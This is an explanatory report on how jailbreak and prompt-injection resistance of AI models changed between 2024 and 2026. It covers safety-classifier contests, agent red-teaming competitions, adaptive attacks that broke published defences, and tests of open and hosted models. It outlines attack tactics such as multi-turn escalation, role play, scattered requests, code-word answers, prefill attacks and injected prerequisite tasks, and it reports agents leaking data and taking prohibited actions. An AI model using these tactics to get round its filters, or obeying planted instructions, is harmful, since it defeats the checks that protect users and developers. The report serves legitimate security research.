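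Concern about gradual persuasion grew in 2024 as models became able to handle longer conversations. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compared sending a harmful request all at once with splitting it over several messages, each of which hid the harmful purpose. For some leading models, the success rates of the two formats differed by as much as 50%.

### How long an expert needs

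The best evidence that some models became harder to jailbreak comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025. The institute measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for one leading system, because a publicly known method worked. For another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and a new method. A jailbreak counted as successful if the system usually complied with requests its developer had trained it to refuse, whether or not its answers were accurate.

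Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and the institute doesn't name them, so the gap could partly reflect a difference between companies. The institute also found that progress was very uneven, with some recent systems still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content.

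The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. It attributes the improvements mainly to companies' work on defences, because differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't.

### Filters around the model

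Anthropic's classifiers are among the defences the institute credits. To build them, Sharma and colleagues began with a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they call a constitution. They had a model write many example requests and answers, added translated and disguised versions, and trained two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and stops the model if the text seems likely to become harmful.

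In a test of early filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 183 people tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that worked on all ten. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. Willison was disappointed that the goal required all ten, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Participants extracted some harmful information, and the filters refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

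A later version refused over 95% of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It needed about 24% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart shows that all 339 passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who failed it. Four participants succeeded on all eight questions, all in the last two days. One had a universal jailbreak, and another came close but had to supply parts of the answers.

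The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could learn from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. In normal use, Anthropic could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the filters.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the original filters. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request through harmless material and had the model put it back together. Others had the model answer in metaphors or code words that made sense only to someone who had seen the request. These disguises can make the answers much worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

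Anthropic's researchers therefore built a filter that reads the request and answer together. They later added a first check that uses less compute than the filter, so that the filter examines only suspicious conversations.

| Filters | Queries by testers | Serious breaks | Breaks per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
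| The same, with a cheaper first check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

A serious break is a method that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The rate of serious breaks roughly halved, but the numbers are small. If the filters in the first two rows were equally strong, the newer one would still look at least this much better by chance about a quarter of the time. The questions and rewards also changed before the third test. Experts outside the reward programme still found universal jailbreaks for the version in that test, using considerable effort and automated tools.

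Testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of testing the system that Anthropic considers ready for everyday use, and the system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. But these tests all concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't show that Claude became harder to use for fraud or hacking.

### Prompt injection in 2025

Prompt injection has no good baseline from earlier years, since Greshake and colleagues didn't measure how often their attacks worked in 2023.

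The largest test in 2025 was a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people attacked agents based on 22 leading models between 8 March and 6 April. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings, and an attack succeeded if it made an agent break a stated policy, for example by showing a user another patient's medical records. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which just over 62,000 succeeded.

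The success rates below are per session, which could include several attempts:

| What the agent did | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopted a goal that conflicted with its rules | 7.0% | No figure |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Participants made every model violate its rules in every category of behaviour they targeted, and newer and more capable models weren't consistently safer. Indirect attacks were most effective at making agents take prohibited actions, which is the main danger of giving a model tools. This isn't a controlled comparison, because participants chose their own methods. However, Lakera also found that indirect attacks needed fewer attempts.

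Researchers had already published many defences, often reporting success rates for attackers close to zero. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 of them against attackers who could study the defence, see the result of each attempt and revise it. Most of these attackers were programs, but more than 500 people also took part in a competition. SC Media's summary credited human testers with breaking the defences, but the programs also broke most of them.

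| Defence | Meant to stop | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| RPO | Jailbreaks | Adds text to the prompt that a program has chosen to prevent harmful answers | 96% to 98% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
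| PIGuard | Prompt injection | Uses a separate classifier to flag suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Prompt injection | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

A fixed set of old attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time and against Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1%. One attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could help the user. The defense's reminder of the user's request didn't help, because the attack claimed to serve that request.

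These attackers had plenty of computing power, and some could see how confident a classifier was that their text was malicious. Most criminals lack these advantages. Someone who emails a stranger's AI assistant, for example, may never learn whether it read the message. The results show that researchers had overestimated their defences, but they do not show that models were easier to attack in 2025 than in 2023.

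Khodayari and colleagues found in 2026 that planted instructions had low success rates, but nobody had adapted the instructions to the models under test, so these results don't show that models improved either.

### Open models and hosted models

Some of the highest success rates come from tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a Cisco study (Chang, Conley et al., 2025), tested eight of them. The researchers sent each model 1,024 single prompts, then used an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to hold longer conversations aimed at 96 harmful goals. These conversations used five tactics, including role play, gradual escalation and rewording a request after a refusal. An attack counted as successful if the model produced harmful content, revealed private information such as its system prompt, or otherwise broke its restrictions.

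| Model | Single prompt | Many turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.33% | 25.86% |

Cisco's study describes many-turn attacks as two to ten times as successful as single prompts, but its figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times, which is still a large difference for most of the models. Cisco used GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge whether the attacks had worked, and acknowledges that this method could count some failed attacks as successes and some successes as failures. Cisco also sells products that protect models, so it benefits from alarming results. It credits Google's attention to safety for the low success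 rate of attacks on Gemma, but Gemma was also by far the smallest model and may sometimes have failed to follow a complicated request.

Open models need a separate assessment because their developers can't control how people run them. A company that hosts a model can add filters, ban an account or fix a weakness for all users at once, but someone who downloads a model can remove any filters, weaken its refusals and keep using an old copy. Davies estimates that open models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

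Running a model locally also makes it easier to use a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer and has the model continue it. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that this method produced harmful answers from every recent open model tested, often with success rates above 95%.

A company can put its own filters around an open model, so Cisco's results don't measure the risk of every product that uses one. Testing a model without such filters is the right way to assess the risk that someone will misuse it on their own computer.

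Hosted models can also be easy to exploit without their usual protections. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add. The tests used 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 many-turn attacks across all models. The success rate of many-turn attacks ranged from 7.89% against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% against a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode reduced its rate to 43.47%. Of the five tactics, role play had the highest average success rate (29.89%) and gradual escalation had the lowest (20.04%).

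The newer versions in this test weren't consistently harder to exploit. The rate was 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.20% for Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were nearly level at 23.50% and 24.68%. Cisco published these results in May 2026, and developers have released newer models since. The figures aren't directly comparable with Cisco's 2025 results for open models because the prompts differed.

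### When an attacker can try again

A low success rate offers less protection than it seems to if an attacker can keep trying. In the agent competition, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had this chance, regardless of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.034)ⁿ

That is about 29% for 10 attempts, 50% for 20 and 97% for 100. The competition's organisers saw a similar effect when they tested 19 models with 4,700 selected attacks. With one query per behaviour, the models broke their rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours. After ten queries, most models broke them for close to 100%.

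A much lower rate of successful attacks can make a practical difference. Anthropic's filter with a first check that uses less compute allowed five serious breaks in 569,000 queries. At that rate, an attacker would need about 79,000 queries for an even chance of finding one, giving Anthropic many chances to notice.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. About 44 of Cisco's 2,006 single prompts (2.19%) worked against Claude Opus 4.5. Repeating an unsuccessful prompt could eventually work if the model's responses vary between tries, but not if the same 44 prompts always work and the others never do.

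Attackers also learn from failed attempts, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed. Once they find a universal jailbreak, they can reuse it until the developer fixes the weakness. The developer can lower an attacker's chances by banning the account or updating the filter.

Different models can also fail against the same attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that attacks often worked on several models, especially if they had first succeeded against a robust one. Suppose a company uses two filters that each miss 5% of attacks. Only 0.25% of attacks would get past both if the filters' mistakes were independent, but 5% would still get through if both missed the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters didn't stop their adaptive attacks.

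### Whether attackers moved to easier targets

Better resistance to jailbreaks probably doesn't explain why criminals used stolen keys and tampered packages in 2025. Sysdig had described the theft of model access in May 2024, before Anthropic published its classifiers. The clearest improvements also concerned biological and chemical weapons, which matter little to most thieves, such as those who steal keys to resell chatbot time.

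Prompt injection would be a better candidate, because a criminal could reach a company's files with either a planted instruction or a stolen password. But the 2025 competition gives little reason to think that models had become too hard to exploit this way. Criminals may still have preferred stolen passwords as more reliable, but they could have done so even if models had not improved.

Safeguards may have mainly changed which models people misused. The limits on Microsoft's image generator were enough of an obstacle that the network Microsoft sued built tools to get around them. Someone who can't get past a hosted model's filters can switch to an open model instead. Developers could check whether particular kinds of misuse fall after they introduce a new filter, but they couldn't tell from their own records whether the users had given up or downloaded another model.
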